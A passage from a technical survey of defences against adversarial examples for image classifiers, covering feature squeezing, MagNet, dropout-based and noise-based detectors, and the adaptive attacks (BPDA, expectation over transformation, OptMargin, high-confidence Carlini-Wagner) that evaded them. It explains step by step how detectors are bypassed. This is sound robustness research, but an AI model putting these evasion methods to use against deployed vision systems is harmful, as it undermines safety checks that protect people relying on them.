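Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM evade detection because they make larger perturbations than the newer attacks, while the squeezers work best on small ones. This explanation fits FGSM, whose perturbations on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.86 in L2, but not BIM, whose perturbations averaged 0.008 in L∞ and 0.37 in L2. Both BIM averages are smaller than those of the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack (at least 0.012 and 0.45), which the detector caught at least 98% of the time.

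Whether an attack is targeted may also matter. In the table, the detector had a lower detection rate for every untargeted attack than for any targeted one on both colour datasets. An untargeted attack can end in whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, often one that resembles the correct class, and the squeezed copy may well stay in that class. BIM, like PGD, also pushes its examples well past the decision boundary. The experiment cannot separate these causes, because no attack in it ran in both a targeted and an untargeted form. The misses pointed to a weakness that *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) exploited with stronger attack settings.

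### Other ways to simplify the image

Several groups worked on similar detectors at about the same time. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, came to the idea indirectly. Their main detector was a chain of simple classifiers trained on statistics from the network's inner layers, and its training required adversarial examples. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it and trained it on their own attack, it wrongly flagged 92% of normal images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10 as adversarial.

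The lasting part of Li and Li's work was a secondary step. After identifying an image as adversarial, they replaced each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it and classified the result. The share of images with the correct label among the network's top five guesses rose from almost 0% to 73.0%, compared with 86.5% for the unattacked originals. Because the blur restores the correct label so often, it can also serve as a detector if the operator flags images whose label changes. Carlini and Wagner tested the filter in that role and found that it undid 80% of low-confidence examples from their attack. A median filter handles a single extreme pixel better than an average does, because it discards the pixel instead of spreading the change over the block.

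Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, did flag an image whenever its label changed. To keep false alarms down without a threshold, they adjusted the strength of the squeezer to each image. They measured an image's complexity by its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels at brightness level i. An image with an entropy below 4, such as a handwritten digit, gets two brightness levels. One between 4 and 5 gets four levels. Above 5 it gets six, followed by smoothing with a cross-shaped average seven pixels wide, which the filter applies only to pixels where the smoothed value is closer to the original than the rounded value is.

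No single setting worked for both datasets, so the number of levels has to be adjusted for each. Two levels worked best on MNIST. On ImageNet, two levels caught 94% of FGSM examples, but only 58% of the flagged images were adversarial.

Liang and colleagues report a detection rate of 95.00% and a false positive rate of 2.13% over 21,673 adversarial images and as many normal ones, about 80% of them MNIST digits. Summing their counts across attacks gives a false positive rate of about 1% on MNIST and 7% on ImageNet, where the detection rate was about 91%. The method also weakened as perturbations grew, catching 89.56% of FGSM examples on GoogLeNet with a budget of 1/255 and 78.90% with 2/255. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) likewise concludes that the method suits only very small perturbations.

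Liang and colleagues criticised an early version of feature squeezing for using adversarial examples to set its threshold. The conference version avoids this by setting the threshold from normal images alone.

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) replaces the fixed filter with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input from a simplified internal representation. Meng and Chen trained it only on normal images, so it should copy those well and anything unusual badly. One detector measures the reconstruction error, the distance between an image and its copy, and flags images whose error exceeds a threshold. This catches examples that lie far from normal images but can miss small perturbations, which leave a small error.

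Another detector in MagNet therefore compares the classifier's predictions for the image and its copy, as feature squeezing does. Meng and Chen measure the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages how far each of the two probability vectors is from their midpoint. They first divide the logits by a temperature T of 10 or 40, because softmax otherwise turns all large leads into probabilities near 100%. With two classes and T = 10, leads of 10 and 20 logits give probabilities of 73% and 88%. Feature squeezing doesn't rescale the logits, so its score can stay small even when the logits of a very confident prediction change a lot.

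If an image passes MagNet's detectors, the classifier receives the autoencoder's copy of it, which should lack any small perturbation in the original. Meng and Chen count an attack as stopped if a detector flags the image or the classifier labels the copy correctly, so their figures are not detection rates. MagNet stopped more than 99% of examples from nine of ten attacks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it stopped between 76% and 100%, but reduced accuracy on normal images from 90.6% to 86.8%. These attackers did not know about the defence. Meng and Chen acknowledge that MagNet performs much worse against attackers who do, and *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) confirmed this.

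Xu and colleagues compared feature squeezing with MagNet's detectors on their own adversarial examples, setting feature squeezing's thresholds to match MagNet's false positive rates. On MNIST, at a false positive rate of 0.40%, MagNet detected 95.61% of the successful examples and feature squeezing 78.75%. On CIFAR-10, at 1.28%, MagNet detected 50.46% and feature squeezing 61.88%. Feature squeezing's detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell by nearly 23 percentage points when a stricter threshold reduced the false positive rate from 4.93% to 1.28%. For the image service with 1,000,000 normal images and 100 adversarial ones, about one alarm in 208 would be for an adversarial image at the stricter setting, compared with one in 589 at the looser one.

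## Attacks that survive bit-depth reduction and smoothing

An attacker who knows about feature squeezing needs an image that the network misclassifies both before and after squeezing, with nearly the same probabilities each time. In 2017, Warren He and colleagues tried to make such images with an untargeted version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, giving the attacker the network's weights and full knowledge of the defence. They picked 100 random test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and excluded those the network already misclassified. They attacked each squeezer on its own, then a detector that combined two of them, and each adversarial example took up to three minutes to make.

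### Smoothing

Smoothing barely slows an adaptive attacker, because gradients pass through it. The simplest case is the 3 by 3 average that Li and Li used to undo attacks. Each output pixel is a sum of nine input pixels, each multiplied by 1/9. A convolutional layer, the standard building block of image networks, computes the same kind of sum with weights that it learns. A network F behind the blur is therefore just a slightly deeper network,

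F′(x) = F(blur(x))

and the attacker can run an ordinary attack on F′. Carlini and Wagner did this and found that the average distance to an adversarial example did not increase at all. When they attacked F and ignored the blur, they had to triple the size of the change before their examples survived it.

A median filter also passes gradients, even though it is not a weighted sum. Its output is the value of one pixel in the window, so a small change to that pixel changes the output by the same amount, and small changes to the others do nothing. He et al. put the filter in front of the network and optimised the image through both. The attack succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change was 0.205 with a 2 by 2 filter and 0.214 without one. On MNIST, a 3 by 3 filter lowered it from 1.38 to 1.29, and a 5 by 5 filter lowered it to 0.612. The largest filter probably helps the attacker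 because it erases much of a thin pen stroke in a 28 by 28 pixel image, which leaves the network close to a mistake before the attack begins.

### Rounding

Rounding is harder to attack because a small change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the optimiser has no direction to follow. He et al. avoided this problem by running the optimiser on the network without rounding. After every step, they rounded the current image and checked whether the network misclassified the result. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image with the smallest L2 change.

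This procedure doesn't steer the optimiser towards images that survive rounding, and He and colleagues say that it might not work in general. It still succeeded on every image with 1-bit rounding on MNIST and with 3-bit rounding on CIFAR-10, but the changes to the images were larger. The average L2 change rose from 1.38 without rounding to 3.86 on MNIST, and from 0.214 to 0.945 on CIFAR-10. With 3-bit rounding on MNIST, the average was only 1.43.

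They also tried a method that searches only among rounded images. The method, called Gumbel-softmax reparameterisation, gives each pixel a set of probabilities over the allowed levels, draws an image from them, and uses gradients to adjust the probabilities instead of the pixel values. It also succeeded on every image, but with larger changes, averaging 7.49 on MNIST at 1 bit and 2.32 on CIFAR-10 at 3 bits. Most of the CIFAR-10 change comes from rounding the original photograph, which alone changes it by 2.27.

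The pixel values of images made this way are already at the allowed levels, so rounding leaves them unchanged and the rounding squeezer contributes a score of exactly zero. At the 5 bits that Xu and colleagues used for colour images, an attacker can round every pixel value in a photograph to an allowed level without changing any value by more than 0.016.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced a more general solution in 2018, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). When a network computes its loss L on a rounded image q(x), the gradient is the product of the slope of q and the gradient of L at q(x). The slope of q is zero almost everywhere, so the product is zero, even though the gradient of L contains the information that the attacker wants. BPDA keeps the rounding when it computes the prediction and replaces only the slope when it computes the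 gradient. Since q(x) is close to x, the attacker can use the slope of the identity function, which is 1. A gradient step then becomes

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(∇L(q(xₜ)))

where the attacker takes the gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the unrounded one. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.30 behind a 1-bit filter, the gradient favours a brighter pixel, and each step is 0.06. After three steps the pixel is at 0.48 and its rounded copy is still black. The fourth step takes it to 0.54, and the rounded copy turns white. With the true gradient of zero, the pixel would have stayed at 0.30. The method of He and colleagues also moves the pixel, but it takes its gradient from the unrounded image, which the classifier behind the filter never receives.

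BPDA approximates the missing gradient, but rounding still hinders the attacker by discarding small changes. On MNIST, a black pixel must change by more than 0.5 to cross the rounding cutoff, so an L2 change of 3.86 is enough to push about 60 such pixels across. On colour images at 5 bits, a change of 0.032 is enough to move any value to the next level, so rounding provides much less protection once the attacker has usable gradients.

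### The combined detector

He and colleagues then attacked an early version of the full detector, which scored an image by the largest L1 distance between any two of the network's predictions for the original, a rounded copy and a smoothed copy. The attack updated the image using gradients from the original and smoothed copies, weighted equally. Rounding provided no gradient, so the rounded copy affected only the score. They kept an image if the network misclassified it and its score was below 0.3076, the threshold that had worked best for Xu and colleagues on MNIST at the time.

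Xu and colleagues, who later received the attack code, describe it as adding a penalty on the L1 distance to the Carlini-Wagner loss. One way to write such a loss is

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′) + λ · ‖g(x′) − g(x′ₖ)‖₁

where x′ₖ is the squeezed copy, g gives the softmax probabilities, and λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty. The first two terms look for a nearby image with the wrong label, and the third pulls the two predictions together.

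The attack succeeded on every image against the combined detector. The table shows the average L2 change for each defence.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| 2×2 median filter | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Rounding (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, as a detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, the combination required a change 23% larger than rounding alone. On CIFAR-10, it required a smaller change than rounding alone, although the combination should be harder to evade. The 0.945 average for rounding alone is probably an overestimate, since random restarts can find an image that survives rounding without finding the nearest one. The detection threshold of 0.3076 may also explain part of the gap. It allows 15% of the probability to move between classes, so rounding could restore the correct label of a low-confidence image without triggering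 the detector. In either case, the averages are upper limits on the change an attacker needs.

The CIFAR-10 adversarial examples had an average score of 0.168, while the original photographs averaged 0.225. The detector therefore rated the attacked images as slightly more normal than the real ones. On MNIST the adversarial examples averaged 0.209, which passed the early threshold but would not pass a much stricter one.

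### The dispute over thresholds and budgets

The conference version of feature squeezing had a much stricter threshold on MNIST, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. Xu and colleagues reran the attack against this version with their own MNIST network. The untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of images instead of 100%. Targeted attacks succeeded on 44% of images when aimed at the next class and on 24% when aimed at the least likely class. Each example took about 20 seconds, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. Xu and colleagues did not test CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because they had no version of the non-local means filter that the attack could use.

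A threshold of 0.0029 allows only about 0.15% of the probability to move between classes. The simplest way to stay within it is to make the model extremely confident in the wrong class both before and after squeezing. If that class has a probability of at least 99.855% in both predictions, the score cannot exceed 0.0029. Against a single rival class, this requires a lead of about 6.5 logits in each prediction.

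Xu and colleagues also objected that the attack could change an image without limit. Such an attack can always succeed by drawing a different digit, and many of the successful examples were hard to recognise. The objection is fair for the MNIST results, where He and colleagues call an L2 change of 4.76 "still very small", although it is equivalent to turning about 23 black pixels white in a 28 by 28 image.

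To limit the perturbations, Xu and colleagues clipped them at different maximum sizes. At 0.3, a common L∞ budget for MNIST, the success rate fell to 1% for the untargeted attack and 0% for both targeted ones. However, clipping a finished L2 attack does not show what an attacker with an L∞ budget could do. The L2 attack does not directly limit the change to any single pixel, and the largest change in its successful examples averaged between 0.79 and 0.89. Clipping at 0.3 cuts changes of that size by more than half without adjusting other pixels to compensate.

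A linear model shows how clipping an L2 attack can underestimate what an attacker could achieve within an L∞ budget. Suppose one pixel has a weight of 10, 99 pixels have a weight of 1, and the label flips when the score rises by 15. The smallest L2 change that flips the label moves each pixel in proportion to its weight, by 0.75 for the heavy pixel and 0.075 for each of the others. After clipping at 0.3, the score rises by only 10.5 and the attack fails. An attacker who optimises for the L∞ budget can instead move every pixel by 0.14 and succeed with less than half the budget. The rates of 0% and 1% are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve at 0.3.

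A proper L∞ attack might still do badly on MNIST. The 1-bit filter removes a change of 0.3 from most MNIST pixels, so the rounded adversarial image will stay close to the rounded original, which the network nearly always classifies correctly. An attacker would have to fool the network using mainly the grey pixels at the edges of the strokes. Neither He and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues ran this attack, so neither group established how robust the detector is at 0.3.

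This argument for the detector does not hold for colour images. Rounding to 5 bits does not block changes of the usual size, and the final CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.1402 is almost four times looser than the 0.3076 that He and colleagues had to meet. The final detector uses different squeezers, including non-local means, so it might still catch some of their examples, but not because of a stricter threshold.

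### Stronger attacks that ignore the detector

In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Yash Sharma and Pin-Yu Chen evaded the final detector without using it in the attack. They used the same networks and thresholds as Xu and colleagues, with 100 random images from each dataset, and strengthened existing attacks until the examples evaded detection. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, this meant raising κ, the lead that the wrong class must have over the others, above the value of 10 used in the original experiments.

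They also used the elastic-net attack (EAD), which adds a penalty β‖x′ − x‖₁ to the Carlini-Wagner loss. The penalty favours large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many. The table shows the untargeted results, where an attack succeeded if the network misclassified the image and the detector accepted it.

| Dataset | κ | Carlini-Wagner success | Average L∞ change | EAD success | Average L∞ change |
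|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 0.57 | 24% | 0.88 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 0.67 | 80% | 0.92 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 0.75 | 95% | 0.96 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 0.83 | 97% | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.03 | 46% | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.07 | 78% | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 0.13 | 94% | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 0.24 | 100% | 0.32 |

With a larger lead, squeezing has to move the logits further to change the label. If the lead stays large, the label's softmax probability stays near 100% in both predictions, so the score stays close to zero. EAD's advantage on MNIST probably comes from its large changes to single pixels, which more easily cross the 1-bit filter's cutoff.

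At κ = 10, the original setting, the detector caught every targeted Carlini-Wagner example on CIFAR-10, as Xu and colleagues had found, but missed 32% of the untargeted ones. Because both sets came from the same attack, this result supports the suspicion that untargeted examples are harder to detect.

The same approach works with the basic iterative method. The detector had caught 55% of these attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.008. Sharma and Chen raised the budget and reached 100% untargeted success with an average L∞ change of 0.07, more than twice the common budget of 8/255, though they judged the changes barely visible. On MNIST, the same attack needed an average change of 0.90, and they acknowledge that the digits looked clearly distorted.

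The MNIST results don't settle the dispute over the 0.3 limit that Xu and colleagues proposed, because the average L∞ change was above 0.5 in every experiment. The CIFAR-10 results are more damaging, because an attacker who didn't know about feature squeezing could beat it most of the time by raising κ to 30, with an average L∞ change of 0.07 and an average L2 change of 0.71.

### Random cutoffs

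Xu and colleagues suggested random squeezers as a countermeasure, since an attacker who optimises against one exact filter may fail against another. They replaced the 1-bit filter's fixed cutoff of 0.5 with a random one, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0625. They then attacked this detector with the earlier examples and with new ones optimised against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 at once. None of these attacks limited the size of the change.

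| MNIST attack | Fixed cutoff | Random cutoff | Random cutoff, attacker uses three cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 68% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| Next class | 44% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| Least likely class | 24% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

Optimising against three cutoffs works because a pixel that rounds to white at 0.6 also rounds to white at any lower cutoff, and about 89% of the randomly drawn cutoffs fall between 0.4 and 0.6. The method is a small version of expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many random draws. It makes the attack more reliable but needs larger changes to the image. For the untargeted attack, the average L2 change of successful examples rose from 2.80 to 3.63, and Xu and colleagues report that many of the images looked suspicious or unrecognisable.

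In the last row of the table, the three-cutoff attack succeeded against the random detector 28.5% of the time, compared with 24% for the original attack against the fixed detector. Random cutoffs should not make the detector easier to beat, so the original attack probably missed adversarial examples that existed. This is another reason to read the 68%, 44% and 24% as lower limits.

### Ten detectors and one that used dropout

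In 2017, Carlini and Wagner studied ten detectors from seven papers. Feature squeezing was not among them, but the outcome was similar. Six performed much worse than their designers had believed, even against a static attacker using a strong attack, and an adaptive attacker could defeat all ten. By Carlini and Wagner's count, five gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. This count understates the benefit of one detector, which made attacks on CIFAR-10 about five times as hard by adding randomness inside the network.

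The detector, by Reuben Feinman and colleagues, uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random subset of a network's units. Feinman and colleagues left dropout on during classification, ran each image through the network many times, and measured how much the predictions varied:

U(x) = (average of ‖F_r(x)‖²) − ‖average of F_r(x)‖²

Here F_r is the network with one random dropout pattern r, and both averages are over the runs. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is zero. If half the runs put all the probability on one class and the other half put it on another, U is 0.5. The detector flags an image when U exceeds a threshold, which Carlini and Wagner set at 0.02 on MNIST. At that setting it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples with a false positive rate below 1%. When the attacker ignored the detector, it also caught 75% of Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST and 95% on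 CIFAR-10.

In their first adaptive attack, Carlini and Wagner treated detection as an extra class, whose logit grew with U, and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the combined network. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They attributed the failure to their loss function. U depends on softmax probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single constant c balanced the loss against the size of the perturbation.

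They replaced that loss with one based on logits. They drew K dropout patterns, fixed each one to create an ordinary network, and summed the usual Carlini-Wagner loss over the K networks. An image that all K networks assign to the target class will probably get the same label under other patterns too, and its U will then be small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. Had they stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have appeared to resist an informed attacker.

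The same problem may have affected the attack that Xu and colleagues reran on MNIST, because the L1 score also depends on softmax probabilities. When the two predictions are very confident but for different classes, the score is nearly 2 and small changes to the image hardly alter it, so a penalty on the score gives the optimiser little gradient to follow at first.

Dropout did force attackers to make larger changes, raising the average L2 change on MNIST from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people would notice. It raised the average on CIFAR-10 to 1.1, though Carlini and Wagner still found the changes imperceptible. Another of the ten detectors, which compared an image's internal features with those of training images, forced a slightly larger change on MNIST, 3.81, but did not work on CIFAR-10. Keeping the weights secret added little to dropout's protection. Examples made on one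 MNIST network fooled another, trained on different data, 90% of the time, and making the changes a further 15% larger raised this to 98%. An attack that works under most dropout patterns already has to fool many slightly different networks, which is nearly the same task as fooling an unseen network.

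## Testing an image by adding random noise

Dropout adds randomness inside the network, but an operator can also add random noise to the image, run the unchanged network on many noisy copies and examine the outputs. Researchers first used the outputs as votes to choose a label, and later to test whether someone had altered the image.

### Voting over nearby points

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, began with an experiment on a single handwritten 0 from MNIST. They used the L2, L0 and L∞ Carlini-Wagner attacks to make the network classify it as each of the other nine digits. They then made 10,000 noisy copies of each adversarial example by randomly changing every pixel by up to 0.3. For most of the adversarial examples, the network labelled a majority of the copies 0, the correct digit.

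Their classifier therefore draws random points from a cube around the image, classifies each one and returns the most common label. They enlarge the cube until accuracy on normal validation images falls below the ordinary network's, then keep the last size before that happens, so they need no adversarial examples to choose the size. Cao and Gong saw the need for people to review flagged images as a main drawback of detectors, and their classifier avoids this by labelling every image. Targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks, which always fooled the ordinary network, succeeded against this classifier less than 20% of the time on MNIST and less than 7% on CIFAR-10.

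Cao and Gong said this happens because adversarial examples are close to the decision boundary, but closeness alone is not enough. With two classes and a flat boundary, symmetric noise flips the label less than half the time, however close the image is. The example at distance 0.005 flips 46% of the time, so the wrong class still gets most of the votes. The correct class can get a majority if the boundary curves around the example or if the noise is biased. On MNIST the noise is biased because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so it can only make a black pixel lighter.

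They also considered an attacker who knows about the vote and enlarges a finished perturbation to move the image further past the boundary. On MNIST, doubling the perturbation worked best, with a success rate of 64%. This attacker only enlarges a perturbation optimised against the ordinary network, and does not search for one that fools the vote.

### An attack that survives the vote

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, did run that search. (Warren He had also led the 2017 attack on feature squeezing.) A vote has no useful gradient, so their attack, OptMargin, replaces it with 20 copies of the network, each of which receives the image shifted by a fixed vector vᵢ. The attack minimises

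‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σᵢ max( Z(x′ + vᵢ)_y − maxⱼ≠y Z(x′ + vᵢ)ⱼ , 0 )

where y is the correct class. Each term in the sum falls to zero once that copy gives a wrong label. Nineteen of the vectors point in random perpendicular directions and the last is zero, so the image must also fool the network without any noise. On CIFAR-10 each of the nineteen has an L2 length of about 1.74, while the random points in the vote lie only about 0.64 from the image. An example that stays misclassified at nineteen distant random points will probably stay misclassified at most nearer ones.

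The table compares OptMargin with the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on normally trained networks. The vote used 100 random points per image. Accuracy is the share of 100 attacked test images that the vote labelled correctly.

| Attack | MNIST, average L2 change | MNIST, accuracy with voting | CIFAR-10, average L2 change | CIFAR-10, accuracy with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 2.05 | 95% | 0.18 | 71% |
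| OptMargin | 4.42 | 1% | 0.25 | 5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 40 | 5.99 | not tested | 0.62 | not tested |

OptMargin had to double the perturbation on MNIST, where people can see it, but on CIFAR-10 it needed only 37% more. That is about a seventh of the L2 change that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows. Voting also helped little against FGSM, which leaves its examples further past the boundary. With voting, accuracy on FGSM examples rose from 9% to 16% on MNIST and fell from 17% to 16% on CIFAR-10.

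He, Li and Song then measured how far each image could be moved in many random directions (1,000 on CIFAR-10) before its label changed. A classifier trained on these measurements distinguished OptMargin examples from normal images with 90.4% accuracy. An adversarial example can therefore keep its wrong label under noise and still respond to noise abnormally. The paper left open whether a better attack could also make these measurements look normal.

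### The log-odds test

Roth and colleagues built their test on the size of that response. It does not matter to the test whether any noisy copy changes its label. For an image x with predicted class y, it works as follows:

1. Compute the logit gap Z(x)ᵢ − Z(x)_y for every other class i.
2. Add random noise to the image many times, recompute the gaps, and average the change in each one. This average is the mean log-odds shift for class i.
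3. Subtract μ and divide by σ, the mean and standard deviation of the same change over noisy copies of normal training images of class y.
4. Flag the image if the standardised shift reaches the threshold τ for at least one class i.

Step 3 is necessary because noise also lowers the network's confidence on normal images, by an amount that depends on the pair of classes. Each ordered pair has its own μ, σ and τ, and there are 90 such pairs in CIFAR-10 and 999,000 in ImageNet.

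Here is an example with invented numbers. A network with three classes gives an image logits of 9.0 for cat, 6.0 for dog and 1.0 for truck, so it predicts cat. The gaps are −3.0 for dog and −8.0 for truck. Four noisy copies give these logits:

| Copy | Cat | Dog | Truck | Change in dog gap | Change in truck gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 2.3 | +2.4 | +2.8 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 2.1 | +1.6 | +2.1 |
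| 3 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 2.2 | +2.8 | +3.0 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 2.2 | +2.0 | +2.5 |
| **Average** | | | | **+2.2** | **+2.6** |

Suppose the dog gap changes by 0.6 on average for normal cat images, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the truck gap changes by 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The standardised shifts are (2.2 − 0.6)/0.5 = 3.2 for dog and (2.6 − 2.0)/0.6 = 1.0 for truck. If both thresholds are 2.0, the dog shift exceeds its threshold and the test flags the image. All four copies are still labelled cat, so a vote among them would have accepted the wrong label.

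The same numbers can be used to guess the original label. Noise tends to push an adversarial example's scores back towards the correct class, so the simplest correction picks the class whose standardised shift exceeds its threshold by the most. Here that class is dog. The truck gap moved further before standardisation, but noise moves it about that far for any cat image.

### The claimed guarantee

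Roth and colleagues prove less than they claim in their abstract, where they say they provide conditions under which detection with these statistics "is guaranteed to be effective". They treat the network as a feature map φ(x) followed by a linear layer, so the logit for class i is wᵢ · φ(x), where wᵢ is that class's weight vector. The gap between the logits of a wrong class z and the correct class y* then depends on the features only along the direction w_z − w_y*.

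They prove that an attacker who could set the features directly, within a constraint set closed under orthogonal projection, would do best to move them straight along w_y − w_y*. They also prove that any feature change that switches the label from y* to y has a non-negative component along this direction. Finally, they show that a small enough step of a standard gradient method moves the features closer to a chosen target if the step moves them at least partly towards it. Together, these results explain why gradient attacks push the features in a predictable direction.

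None of the three results involves noise. They are linked to detection by a conjecture that common attacks on many existing networks find perturbations that fit one particular image too closely to survive noise. If so, adding noise partly undoes the attack and moves the gap back towards the correct class. The conjecture already assumes most of this conclusion. It also leaves open how far the gap will move compared with its shift for a normal image, and whether the test flags anything depends on that comparison.

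The conjecture also covers only the perturbations that common attacks find, not every misclassified point within the perturbation budget. In their conclusion, Roth and colleagues leave open which networks behave as they describe and whether any criterion could certify that the method protects a given network.

### Detection results

Roth and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. They attacked them with 20 steps of L∞ PGD, using the smallest budget that fooled the network on almost all images, which was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. Varying the number of steps from 10 to 1,000 hardly changed the detection rate.

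| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy under PGD | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 96.2% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7-layer CNN | 93.8% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-layer CNN | 73.5% | 14.5% | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 76.5% | 7.2% | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 77.0% | 7.2% | 0.8% | 99.8% |
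| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 69.2% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | VGG-11 | 70.1% | 5.7% | 0.5% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 73.3% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 99.9% |

These rates are much better than feature squeezing's. At the Wide ResNet's rates, the image service with 1,000,000 normal images and 100 adversarial ones would get about 2,000 false alarms, and one alarm in 21 would be genuine.

The test takes a lot of computation. Roth and colleagues used uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli noise (where each random value takes one of two levels) at several strengths, and drew 256 noisy copies of the image for each combination. They then took the majority verdict across combinations. Even with a single strength per type of noise, this requires 768 forward passes through the network for each image, compared with four for feature squeezing with three squeezers. Using only the best combination and fewer copies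 cut the running time by an order of magnitude without a large drop in performance.

Roth and colleagues call the test attack-agnostic, but unlike the designers of feature squeezing, they set its thresholds using held-out adversarial images as well as normal ones. This choice appears to matter, because the test did worse on a different kind of attack. On the 7-layer CNN, it caught 96.1% of L2 PGD examples with a false positive rate of 1.0%, but only 91.6% of L2 Carlini-Wagner examples with a false positive rate of 4.8%. Roth and colleagues expected calibrating on L2 attacks to improve these figures.

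Feature squeezing had caught 100% of L2 Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 at a similar false positive rate, so the log-odds test did worse there. Against L∞ attacks, Roth and colleagues compare their 99% with 55% for feature squeezing, but the 55% came from a different network and a perturbation limit of 0.008, about a quarter of theirs. In their own experiments, the log-odds test detects fewer examples as the attack gets weaker, so the lower limit probably explains part of the gap.

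### Recovering the original label

Some systems have no safe default when they reject an image. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, give the example of a self-driving car that detects a manipulated road sign. If the car ignores the sign, it may drive past a stop sign, and if it always stops, it may stop at a speed limit sign.

Roth and colleagues improved on the simple correction by training a small logistic regression classifier for each predicted class. Each classifier takes the standardised shifts for all the other classes (nine numbers on CIFAR-10) and outputs the corrected label. On the Wide ResNet, accuracy under PGD rose from 2.6% to 92.7%, while accuracy on normal images fell only from 96.2% to 96.0%. Accuracy under PGD reached 89.5% on the 7-layer CNN and 67.6% on the 4-layer one. They trained these classifiers on PGD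 examples, and accuracy on the 7-layer CNN dropped to 77.9% for Carlini-Wagner examples. They did not run the correction on ImageNet because it required too much computation.

They argue that the correction is hard to attack because its inputs are few and random and the classifier is shallow. Of these properties, only the randomness is an obstacle to an attacker, and expectation over transformation was designed to handle it. Gradients pass easily through a shallow classifier.

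Morimoto and colleagues replace the random noise with another attack. Starting from an image that a detector has flagged, their method follows the gradient that lowers the network's confidence in the current label and stops as soon as the label changes. The new label is the method's estimate of the original one. Since a minimal-distortion example lies just across the boundary from its correct class, the smallest change that alters its label usually restores the correct one. The method needs no training or preset strength, but it relies on the detector. If the detector flags a normal image that the network had classified correctly, the second attack makes the network misclassify it.

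The harder cases are examples further from the boundary, such as those from some black-box attacks, and targeted examples pushed into a class the network had considered unlikely. Morimoto and colleagues tested the method on image and speech recognition with up to seven attacks, including targeted and black-box ones. They report that it was more stable across attacks than both simplifying the input and an earlier method that removes the parts of the input the network focuses on. An attacker who knows about the second attack can place the example nearest to some third class, so that the correction produces another wrong label.

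### An attacker who knows about the noise

Roth and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker that, at each PGD step, averages the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, using the same noise as the detector. For this experiment, they raised the allowed false positive rate from 1% to 5%. The last two columns give accuracy after label correction and, for comparison, the accuracy of an adversarially trained network of the same design under ordinary PGD.

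| CIFAR-10 network | False positive rate | Detection rate | Corrected accuracy under attack | Adversarially trained network under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 4.5% | 71.4% | 56.0% | 55.2% |
| 7-layer CNN | 2.8% | 75.5% | 56.6% | 44.4% |
| 4-layer CNN | 4.1% | 81.3% | 56.5% | 40.4% |

Roth and colleagues write in their introduction that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector", but their own figures contradict this. On the Wide ResNet, such an adversary had an undetected success rate of between 26% and 29%, even though the detector was allowed far more false alarms than before. On the same network, label correction's margin over adversarial training was 37 percentage points against the static attacker but less than one point against the aware one.

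It is also unclear which attack produced these figures. In the first version of the paper, from February 2019, Roth and colleagues describe running PGD separately on noisy copies of the image and averaging the resulting perturbations. In the conference version, they describe averaging the loss across the copies instead, which is a stronger attack because every step takes all the copies into account. They report identical results in both versions.

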